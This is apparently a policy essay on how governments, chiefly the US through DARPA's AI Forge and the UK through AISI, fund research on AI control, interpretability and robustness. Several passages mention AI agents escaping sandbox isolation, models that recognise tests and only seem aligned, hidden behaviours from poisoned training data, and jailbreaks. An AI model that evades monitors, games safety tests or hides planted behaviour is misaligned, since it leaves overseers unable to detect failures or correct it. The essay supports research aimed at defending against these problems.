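On 29 November 2026 the directors of UK AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they believe AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they described themselves as highly uncertain (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said of today's safety techniques that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also think AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement have come much closer in recent months.

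Evidence on AI capabilities is more precise than evidence on oversight can be. UK AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. At one doubling every five months, the tasks would become almost 150 times longer during a three-year research grant. Oversight has no agreed unit like task length, so nobody can plot its progress against that of capabilities.

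Burnham responded by proposing four principles for an international agreement. The first, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Governments can agree on that quickly, but finding out whether a particular company meets it requires research. UK AISI has to propose standards before the next G20 meeting.

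### Useful time or false confidence?

Supporters of control research think imperfect safeguards can keep AI systems manageable while researchers look for something better. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He hopes AI systems will help find the solution.

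There is an argument for funding several approaches, provided they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If three methods each have a 40% chance of working and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 78%. If all three rely on tests that models can recognise, they could all fail together, and that chance may be little better than 40%.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies ask the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, partly to allow time to strengthen oversight. Selsam replies that a slower pace won't be enough if models only seem aligned, because researchers would use the extra time to collect misleading results. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving similarly fears that the answers will come too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human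 AI kills everyone at about 50%.

Safeguards can also encourage companies to take more risk. If a monitor prevents 90% of the harm from each agent and the company responds by using 20 times as many agents, total harm doubles. OpenAI presumably felt safer running hundreds of agents at once because each had its own sandbox. But without sandboxes, the company would still have wanted to test its models, and the results might have been worse.

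Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone would notice that a safeguard had stopped working. Even a temporary safeguard gives a company time if the company can tell when it fails and pull back, but one that fails unnoticed could be worse than none. Developing tests that predict real behaviour is therefore the most pressing control problem, followed closely by research on what training instils. Companies will pay for much of the work on sandboxes and emergency stops because they need both to run their own agents, but they have less reason to pay outsiders to show that either has failed.

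## How can a government decide which gaps to fund first?

There are good reasons to fund shared tests of interpretability tools, defences against poisoned training data and safety tests that predict real behaviour, but no agency can fund everything at once. The usual way to choose is to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do for each problem and start with the one where it would do the most.

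### What an extra dollar achieves

That amount is hard to guess directly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice, breaks it into three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

A government can compare gaps by three criteria, which funders usually call importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests a share of 10–100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Neglectedness depends on current spending. An extra million dollars doubles the funding of a field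 that has one million but barely changes that of a field that has a billion.

In practice, the calculation is importance times tractability, divided by current spending. Here it is for three gaps, with invented figures:

| Gap | Harm avoided if solved | Share solved by doubling spending | Current spending | Harm avoided per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests that predict real behaviour | $80 billion | 5% | $100 million | $40 |
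| A full account of how networks work | $200 billion | 2% | $200 million | $20 |
| Defences against prompt injection | $40 billion | 10% | $400 million | $10 |

The tests come first. But if Dan Selsam of OpenAI is right that models will soon recognise almost every test, doubling the spending might solve only 1% of the problem rather than 5%. The return would then drop to $8, and the tests would come last. The same would happen if the 5% were right but companies already spent another $400 million on such tests without telling anyone. An outside funder would struggle to rule out either possibility.

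The ranking also changes as a gap receives more money. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. The first extra $100 million for tests would solve 5%, but the next 5% would cost $200 million. The return would then fall to $20, the same as for research on how networks work, so an agency with more than $100 million has good reason to fund more than one gap.

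Applicants can improve their ranking by redefining the problem, since a narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score better than a broad one. For example, "prompt injection through invoices" might rank above "robustness" even if the work is the same. Low spending can also be a misleading sign of a gap, because a field may be small after capable people tried it and gave up.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The percentages in the 80,000 Hours formula cancel out, so a funder who can estimate what $10 million would achieve in a field doesn't need to know how much funding the field already has. Neglectedness helps when that estimate is too hard to make directly.

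### A survey of 53 experts

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked researchers to make that direct estimate for 105 areas of technical research. IAPS invited 515 people, mostly researchers who had published in those areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the respondents worked at universities, and only one reported working mainly for a government. They rated the areas they knew, five each on average.

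Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. These are some of the results:

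| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| Understanding the mechanisms of models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 3–4 |
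| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 4 |

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Research on groups of agents also scored well, while theories of how neural networks learn scored near the bottom.

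The ranking depends heavily on the size of the grant. Respondents thought access control and poisoned data were important problems but doubted that $10 million would achieve much on either, though a government can spend ten times that. O'Brien and colleagues suggest grants of under $10 million for independent testing, oversight tools and experiments with groups of agents, and larger programmes, lasting two to five years, to secure AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

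The order of the top areas is fragile. All three people who rated the importance of the highest-scoring area gave it a 5, and if one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. The scores also measure agreement rather than quantities. The highest score in the table is less than twice the lowest, whereas changing one assumption in the invented example cut the return to a fifth of its original value.

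People may also overrate their own field. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous, but 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. I'd treat the survey as a useful list of candidates, but it gives little evidence about the difference between the areas ranked fourth and twelfth. IAPS nevertheless cited it when advising on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research.

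A better survey would ask more people and let them revise their answers. MIT Sloan describes a study that did this with the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds. The study assessed the severity of AI risks up to 2030, so it could help a funder estimate a gap's importance, but not its tractability.

### Agendas that mostly list

Governments more often set priorities in meetings. DARPA chose AI Forge's challenges this way, and the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) announced a two-day meeting on research priorities at the NSF's request.

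The best-known international effort to set priorities is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It combines proposals from earlier research agendas, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and was revised with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. This process is good at finding research that nobody objects to, but less suited to ranking it, because some participant works on whichever topic would be ranked last and is likely to object.

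*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a second meeting in May, goes a little further and identifies three areas as critical after the past year's events: the growing misuse of AI, the safety of open-weight models, and tests and controls for AI systems that resist oversight. Each area could contain dozens of projects, and the document doesn't say how to divide money between them.

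The *2026 Singapore Consensus* is more helpful in identifying problems where research is not the main obstacle. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main constraints are common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Funding another detection method would do little if companies don't use the ones they have.

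The agenda also identifies research that rivals can share without losing much, such as risk thresholds and ways to verify agreements. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. A government can use the same test to decide which projects to fund jointly with other countries.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but it deliberately makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. A funder can use the report to judge how serious a problem is, but will need another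 source to rank the gaps.

All three efforts point to unreliable safety tests. The survey's respondents wanted better ways to find abilities that models hide, the *2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for tests that still work when a model recognises them, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three efforts were independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and sits on the Singapore steering committee, and two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore document also worked on the report.

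### When the answer is needed

None of these rankings fully accounts for how soon a result is needed. Suppose companies have a 50% chance of needing a particular safeguard within *m* years, and the chance of needing it stays the same from year to year. A project lasting *t* years then has a probability of 0.5^(*t*/*m*) of finishing before the safeguard is needed.

| Length of project | Even chance of need within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
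|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 84% | 93% |
| 3 years | 35% | 59% | 81% |
| 5 years | 18% | 42% | 71% |

If *m* is two years, a five-year project has to be four times as valuable as a one-year project to rank equally. In the invented example, this moves prompt injection defences ahead of a full account of how networks work. If the full account takes five years, its return falls from $20 to about $3.50 per dollar, while the return on defences that take one year falls from $10 to about $7.

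The penalty is smaller if a late result still has some use. If it keeps 30% of its value, the one-year project is worth nearly twice as much as the five-year one. A defence against poisoned data would probably remain useful for years, while a test designed for one generation of models might not.

The choice of *m* matters a great deal, and recent forecasts have tended to make it too long. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

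The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. He also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

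Short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP, according to Todd. So not everything happens earlier than forecast. But a five-year grant depends on long-range forecasts, which have been the least accurate.

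If a funder assumes *m* is ten years but it is really two, it will think a five-year project has a 71% chance of finishing in time, but the true chance is 18%. It can limit the harm from this error by requiring something usable every year, such as a tool that explains part of a network, and not just a final result. Long projects may also finish sooner than planned if AI systems do more of the research.

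### Safer or only more capable?

A project can meet its targets and still leave AI no safer. More capable models score higher on most tests, including many labelled as safety tests, so a researcher can raise a safety score by making the model more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this is possible.

They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they looked for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This gave each model *i* a single capability score:

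*cᵢ* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Here *B*ᵢⱼ is the model's score on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test. This single score accounted for 71% of the variation between models. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite.

On about half of the benchmarks, safety scores closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. These are roughly as high as the correlation between maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, was negatively correlated with capability (−0.28 to −0.43). More capable models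 also tended to be more sycophantic, repeating the user's opinion, and to know more that could help someone make a biological weapon, so safety scores on those tests fell as capability rose (correlations of −0.67 and −0.88).

These numbers help a funder judge additionality. If a safety property improves whenever models get better, companies will probably deliver it without a grant. If it gets worse as models improve, the need for outside research grows. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary capability work as safety research when they apply for money.

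The choice of formula can determine what a test measures. Researchers often use the Brier score to measure how well a model estimates its own uncertainty. The score is the average squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, so a model can improve it by getting more answers right. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure of calibration alone, which checks, for example, whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, had a correlation of 0.20. A grant for better uncertainty estimates should use the calibration measure.

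The method has weaknesses. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a reader called nostalgebraist pointed out that one of the paper's diagrams relies on a "slope" that its methods section never mentions. Slope matters because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. If 26 models all score between 90% and 91% on a safety test, the correlation with capability could be perfect even though greater capability barely helps. A correlation also can't show what caused the improvement, since the companies that train the most capable models may also put the most effort into safety.

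Ren and colleagues left out transparency and hidden behaviours planted in training because neither had well-established benchmarks. Their results are therefore of little help in judging most of the interpretability and poisoning research that governments might fund. The models they tested are also more than two years old.

Later work has extended the criticism to newer tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found almost no relationship between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour across all the models it tested, though results from small groups of models were unstable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same label usually rank models similarly if they measure capability, but often don't if they measure safety. Some correlations for refusals and bias were negative.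 The safety tests may disagree because safety has many separate parts, rather than because the tests are bad.

A low score can also be the wrong thing to worry about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could rate as less safe than GPT-2, a much older model, only because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon. Developers of safety benchmarks interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often didn't know how anyone was using their work, and some questioned whether such benchmarks mean much.

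A funder can ask for better evidence than a single score. It could require researchers to apply a new technique to a fixed model, then report the change in safety alongside any change in general ability. For agents, it could also require several tests of the same property. If a technique improves the result on only one of them, the gain probably reflects something specific to that test rather than an improvement in the property.

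### Rival views of what comes first

Some disagreements about priorities come from different beliefs about how AI will develop, and no scoring system will settle them. People who would fund interpretability first think other safeguards depend on knowing what a model is doing. If behavioural tests stop being informative, researchers may have to look inside a model to learn its aims. The survey gives this view some support, since all three people who rated the importance of understanding models' reasoning gave it a 5. But companies said in 2025 that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years. If there is an even chance of needing the result within two years, a ten-year project has only a 3% chance of finishing in time.

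People who prioritise control in the narrow sense don't want to wait for that understanding. A company can limit an agent's permissions or delay its payments now, whatever the agent's aims are. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google DeepMind and staff at UK AISI have endorsed this approach, which Redwood Research developed. It suits a short deadline, but it has to keep working as agents get better at evading it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already found a way to communicate from sandboxes meant to isolate them. A government that funded only control would also be relying on others to find something more lasting.

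A third group would spend more on society's defences and less on the models. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* made societal resilience a separate research area for the first time because efforts to prevent harm had left gaps. It estimates that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. No company can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, but patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA protects people whichever model an attacker uses. These measures do less about loss of control, when a developer can't correct its own AI system, so the case for resilience is strongest for misuse. Some of them also need regulation or installation more than research.

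The most pessimistic view is that safety research can't catch up unless AI development slows down. Geoffrey Irving's fear that the answers will come too late fits this view, as does the frontier company employees' request for tools to pace AI development. If a slowdown meant that the chance of needing a safeguard reached 50% in four years instead of two, the timing table gives a five-year project a 42% chance of finishing in time, up from 18%, while a one-year project's chance rises only from 71% to 84%. A slowdown would therefore most help the ambitious research that currently looks too slow to fund, unless Selsam is right that the experiments would mislead.

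A research funding agency can pay for work that would make an AI slowdown enforceable, even though it can't order one. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for mechanisms built into hardware that would let companies, and perhaps states, prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. These mechanisms have to exist before an agreement can rely on them, so even a government that doubts it will ever want a slowdown has a reason to start funding them early.

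## What does the United States fund?

The main US programme for this research is AI Forge, which explicitly covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed DARPA to lead a programme on all three with the NSF and the Commerce Department centre now called CAISSI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* had urged the White House science office and the NSF to make this kind of research a priority in the plan. The plan provides no funding, which has to come from Congress or the agencies' existing budgets.

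### How AI Forge works

DARPA first consulted the likely users of the research. At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of problems, which DARPA published in June as 15 challenges, five in each area. At the same time, it asked US universities to describe what they could contribute. DARPA took the nearly 130 responses as proof of urgent national demand, but they are weak evidence of it because respondents only had to fill in an eight-page form for a chance of funding.

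Involving the companies helps because they know what they are already working on and can steer public money away from it. But a company is unlikely to propose research that would show its own safeguards failing.

According to *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), DARPA leads the programme, the NSF co-leads it, and both provide the basic funding. Frontier companies sit on an advisory board and contribute credits for using their models. In return, they can expect early software releases, a share in the intellectual property and a pool of possible recruits.

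Universities apply in stages, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's website:

1. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge to Riverside Research, the organisation that administers the programme.
2. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
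4. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, so Carnegie Mellon, with its many AI groups, gets the same single entry as a small college. If it has three strong ideas, its administrators decide which one the council sees. However, a researcher can also join another university's team without using up the home university's entry. The limit keeps down the number of applications, but if all 129 institutions listed in August applied and five won, the success rate would still be about 4%.

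Only universities and military academies can lead a project. A nonprofit such as METR or Redwood Research could join only as a partner and with Riverside's approval, even though nonprofits developed much of control research in the narrow sense. National laboratories can't take part.

In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to limit all key personnel to US citizens and permanent residents. The first call for proposals applied that limit only to principal investigators, so someone on a temporary H-1B work visa can now serve as a project's technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, still has to file a separate justification and get approval before joining the pitch. This adds work for laboratories with international staff at the point where speed matters most.

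The terms on intellectual property are the most useful part of the design. Project teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them, and DARPA told universities that couldn't accept shared intellectual property not to respond. This addresses Arrow's problem that a finding is worth most when everyone can use it for free. Companies will benefit, along with their rivals and customers.

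### How much money, and has any of it gone out?

By early December 2026, DARPA had not announced any awards or a total budget. GovSignals listed no active projects in August, and the first cycle has since closed.

In June, DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. If "several" means five to ten, the programme would spend between about $4 million and $30 million a year, or 1% to 6% of the roughly $480 million that philanthropic funders plan to give in 2026. A few very large projects could raise the programme's spending further.

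The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including overhead. If overhead takes a third, $1 million is left for research. With postdoctoral researchers at $110,000 a year and doctoral students at $80,000, a professor could employ five of each and have $50,000 left towards the fifth of her own time that the rules require. Projects also receive computing power and model credits, with no fixed limit, so the support may be worth much more than the cap. A team of ten is large for a university. But a professor who wins funding in the spring can't recruit ten people for a project that ends the following spring, so most of them will already work in her laboratory or someone else's. Moretti and colleagues expect public money in this situation to move researchers around without adding to the total amount of research.

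The short projects suit a field that changes quickly, but the programme has already lost most of that advantage in setting up. In the earlier timing example, with an even chance of needing a safeguard within two years, a one-year project that starts at once has a 71% chance of finishing before the need arises. The Action Plan came out in July 2025. If the first teams begin in January 2027, they will finish two and a half years after the plan, and the chance measured from July 2025 drops to 42%.

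Some of the delay comes from public accountability, since a donor doesn't have to invite every university in the country to apply. The nonprofit Resolution got its $160 million after six weeks of talks. AI Forge only has to build its forum, contracts and website once, so later cycles could move much faster. Marge promises a new cycle every six months and contrasts this with the government's "multi-year, rigid" procurement. But universities were due to get the next schedule on 23 October, and on 25 November the programme's website still listed that date as upcoming.

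### What changed in the second cycle

For the second cycle, DARPA cut the list from 15 challenges to nine and added a fourth area, assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the nine challenges, and the table paraphrases their titles.

| Area | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 challenges | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
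| Control | 5 challenges | Keep agents within authorised limits; check that they can still be steered when goals change; control automated research |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 challenges | Keep working against attackers who adapt; recover from a successful attack |
| Assurance | None | Verify scientific results that exceed human expertise; keep the case for trusting a system up to date |

A shorter list of challenges makes sense for a programme this size. With five to ten awards a year spread over 15 challenges, at least a third would get nothing, and hardly any would get two teams trying different methods.

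The new area partly regroups existing work. The challenge on judging AI-generated science used to sit under interpretability, where it fitted badly. The other assurance challenge goes further than its nearest predecessor, whose goal was tests that predict how an agent will behave once deployed. An assurance case may become wrong within months if the supplier replaces the model, so somebody has to work out which changes should trigger a new review. The control challenge on automated research is timely, given how much of their own research the frontier companies now hand to agents.

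Three topics that had their own challenges in the first cycle no longer do: poisoned training data, defending groups of agents against a subverted member, and building credible benchmarks for robustness. Teams may be able to fit these under the broader new headings. Data poisoning is the most worrying omission, because companies earn little by fixing it. The challenge about recovering from an attack covers what to do after a poisoned model's hidden behaviour appears, but well-hidden behaviour may appear only when it does the damage.

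### What earlier programmes left behind

The United States funded programmes in this area before AI Forge. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency spent more than $2 billion under AI Next, a campaign that began in 2018. Most of that money went to making AI more capable or useful, but several programmes of the past decade addressed interpretability, robustness or control.

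DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid university and company teams to build systems that could explain their decisions. The teams tested the explanations on people, which was unusual then. Users generally preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved users' performance only on some tasks and took effort to read. These results suggest that explanations alone may not be enough to let people supervise AI agents.

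GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, was DARPA's programme on attacks that fool AI systems. Its teams worked mainly on systems that recognise images and other sensor data. They also produced Armory, free software that lets researchers run the same attacks against different defences and compare the results.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019 to find hidden behaviours planted in models. Organisers trained large collections of models, planted a trigger in some, and scored research teams on how well they could identify those models. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which was closer to ordinary academic funding, made 11 awards worth $10.9 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided part of the money.

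The first three programmes began before chatbots or agents were widely used. Many of the methods their teams developed don't work on today's systems, but their tests have remained more useful. TrojAI planted a known fault and scored tools on whether they found it. Interpretability tools need this kind of test now, and an organiser can repeat it with each new generation of models. DARPA appears to have drawn a similar lesson, since it says it will judge AI Forge by shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks as well as by new techniques. One-year projects are poorly suited to this work, because somebody has to maintain a benchmark after the team that built it has moved on.

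### Does the national security framing narrow the research?

DARPA presents AI Forge as research for war and intelligence work, where commercial AI falls short. Critics can reasonably worry that this focus shapes what gets studied, who can study it and what counts as success.

The topics are less military than the language used to describe them. Most of the 15 challenges in the June report would suit a bank or a hospital if "mission" were changed to "job". The building firm with the invoice agent needs to trace a failure to something that happened 25 days earlier as much as an army does. Exceptions include keeping secret files apart from public ones and accepting the risks of continual learning. DARPA also requires the work to qualify as fundamental research, a category meant for results that researchers can publish openly.

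The list reflects the concerns of the AI developers and security agencies at the workshop, most clearly in what it leaves out. The first cycle has a challenge on agents subverted by an enemy, but none on honest agents that serve different people and get in each other's way, like those Paliskara and colleagues studied in the clinic's calendar. It also has none on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models, or on keeping models' written reasoning readable. All three topics would fit in a defence programme, and people who run clinics or publish open models might have put them on the list, but those people weren't at the workshop.

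DARPA hypothesizes that the research will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster, and it tells companies that taking part will advance "the readiness of future national security deployment stacks". A project could achieve both goals without making the world safer, if armed forces respond to better safeguards by giving AI agents riskier work. DARPA would answer that armed forces will adopt AI anyway, so they should have safeguards that work. That seems right only if the safeguards are reliable and don't just appear to be.

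The strongest reply to the critics is that military research budgets are large and politically durable, and the public gets much of the benefit when results are open. Moretti and colleagues' findings on crowding in came from this kind of spending. Many of the same researchers would otherwise be applying to the NSF, whose grants are in trouble. So the framing is more a reason to fund the missing topics elsewhere than to object to AI Forge.

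Some money comes from elsewhere. In August 2026, for instance, the Energy Department funded work on protecting the AI that detects faults in the electricity grid, according to the University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026). But such projects are usually tied to a particular application, and nobody is responsible for checking that together they cover the field.

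### A testing centre without a permanent head

CAISSI, the third partner in AI Forge, tests AI models for the federal government. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the 8 November Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). At the $2 million per researcher assumed earlier for frontier companies, that would pay for five researchers. Civil servants cost less, but the centre has to hire from the same small group of specialists.

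The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, Stanciuc reported in July 2026 (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of the centre's parent institute has done both jobs.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This may be the most damaging of its problems. A federal tester with early access to models could gather evidence that no university can, but researchers and buyers can't use findings it doesn't publish. There are sound reasons to withhold some results, such as a working method for making a weapon, but they don't explain why the centre stopped publishing altogether.

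OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to the centre, which tests the company's models. A respected federal tester would be useful to OpenAI because its rivals would face the same tests, and customers would trust a good result more than anything the company could publish about itself.

Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps a bigger budget. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

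Both sides could be right, since an agency can gain money and lose independence at the same time. Which matters more depends largely on whether the centre starts publishing again. If it released its methods and results on a fixed timetable, outsiders could notice when a report was late or a finding seemed weaker than the data supported. While it publishes nothing, they can't tell whether it is testing carefully or being silenced, even if its budget grows.

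The arrangement also affects AI Forge. The centre helped draw up the 15 challenges and ought to be one of the main users of the results, particularly the tests. With $10 million and an acting director, it may struggle to use them.

### The wider science budget

In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up science with AI, so it funds research that uses AI rather than research on whether AI can be trusted. The two overlap a little, because a laboratory that lets an agent run its experiments needs to know when to believe the results, which is one of AI Forge's new assurance challenges. Setting aside 1% of a $5 billion fund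 to check the AI systems it pays for would provide $50 million, more than the top estimate for AI Forge.

The $5 billion pledge is also less generous than it sounds. The money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The NSF could, for example, fund AI for chemistry with money that would otherwise have gone to computer scientists.

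The NSF matters because it is the natural funder for research with no military user. At the same hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the agency was holding up, and about large gaps between planned and actual spending in 2026. He said he didn't know the details and that the NSF needed to be "more deliberative". $1 billion would fund more than 660 projects at AI Forge's first-cycle cap of $1.5 million each. Only a small part would have gone to AI safety, but even 2%, or $20 million, would match several years of AI Forge funding at the lower estimate.

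The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have objected. Kratsios told the committee that too few applicants now propose groundbreaking ideas and that NSF awards would still be based on merit. Review panels do often prefer safe proposals, and DARPA has long relied on programme managers instead. But DARPA's managers are technical specialists who stay for a few years and are accountable for the results. An appointee without a technical background would struggle to judge a proposal on sparse autoencoders, and might avoid funding work that embarrassed a favoured company.

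All of this is small compared with what the government spends on AI itself. The Pentagon has asked for $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the data centres to house them, according to DefenseScoop. That is about a thousand times the top estimate for AI Forge. The comparison is a little unfair because supercomputers cost more than academic research. But a thousandth is still little to spend on learning when these systems fail, given that the government plans to rely on them in war.

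### What Congress could change

Congress could make funding for this research more stable by writing it into law. A programme based on an action plan can end when the administration that wrote the plan leaves office, and one that depends on an agency's general budget has to compete with the agency's other work.

Both chambers of Congress must pass a research bill such as the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act before it can fund any work. If the bill only authorises spending, Congress must then provide the money in a separate appropriations law, and it often provides less than it authorised. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the NSF in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If a bill hasn't passed by then, it lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

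## What do the United Kingdom and other governments fund?

The main US programme funds universities. Britain does much more of the work inside government, at its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models, runs its own research and gives grants to outsiders. A separate public agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is funding an attempt to prove mathematically that AI-controlled systems are safe.

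### A government laboratory with a grants budget

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier companies. Its staff can examine models before release, which few grant holders can do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing framework.

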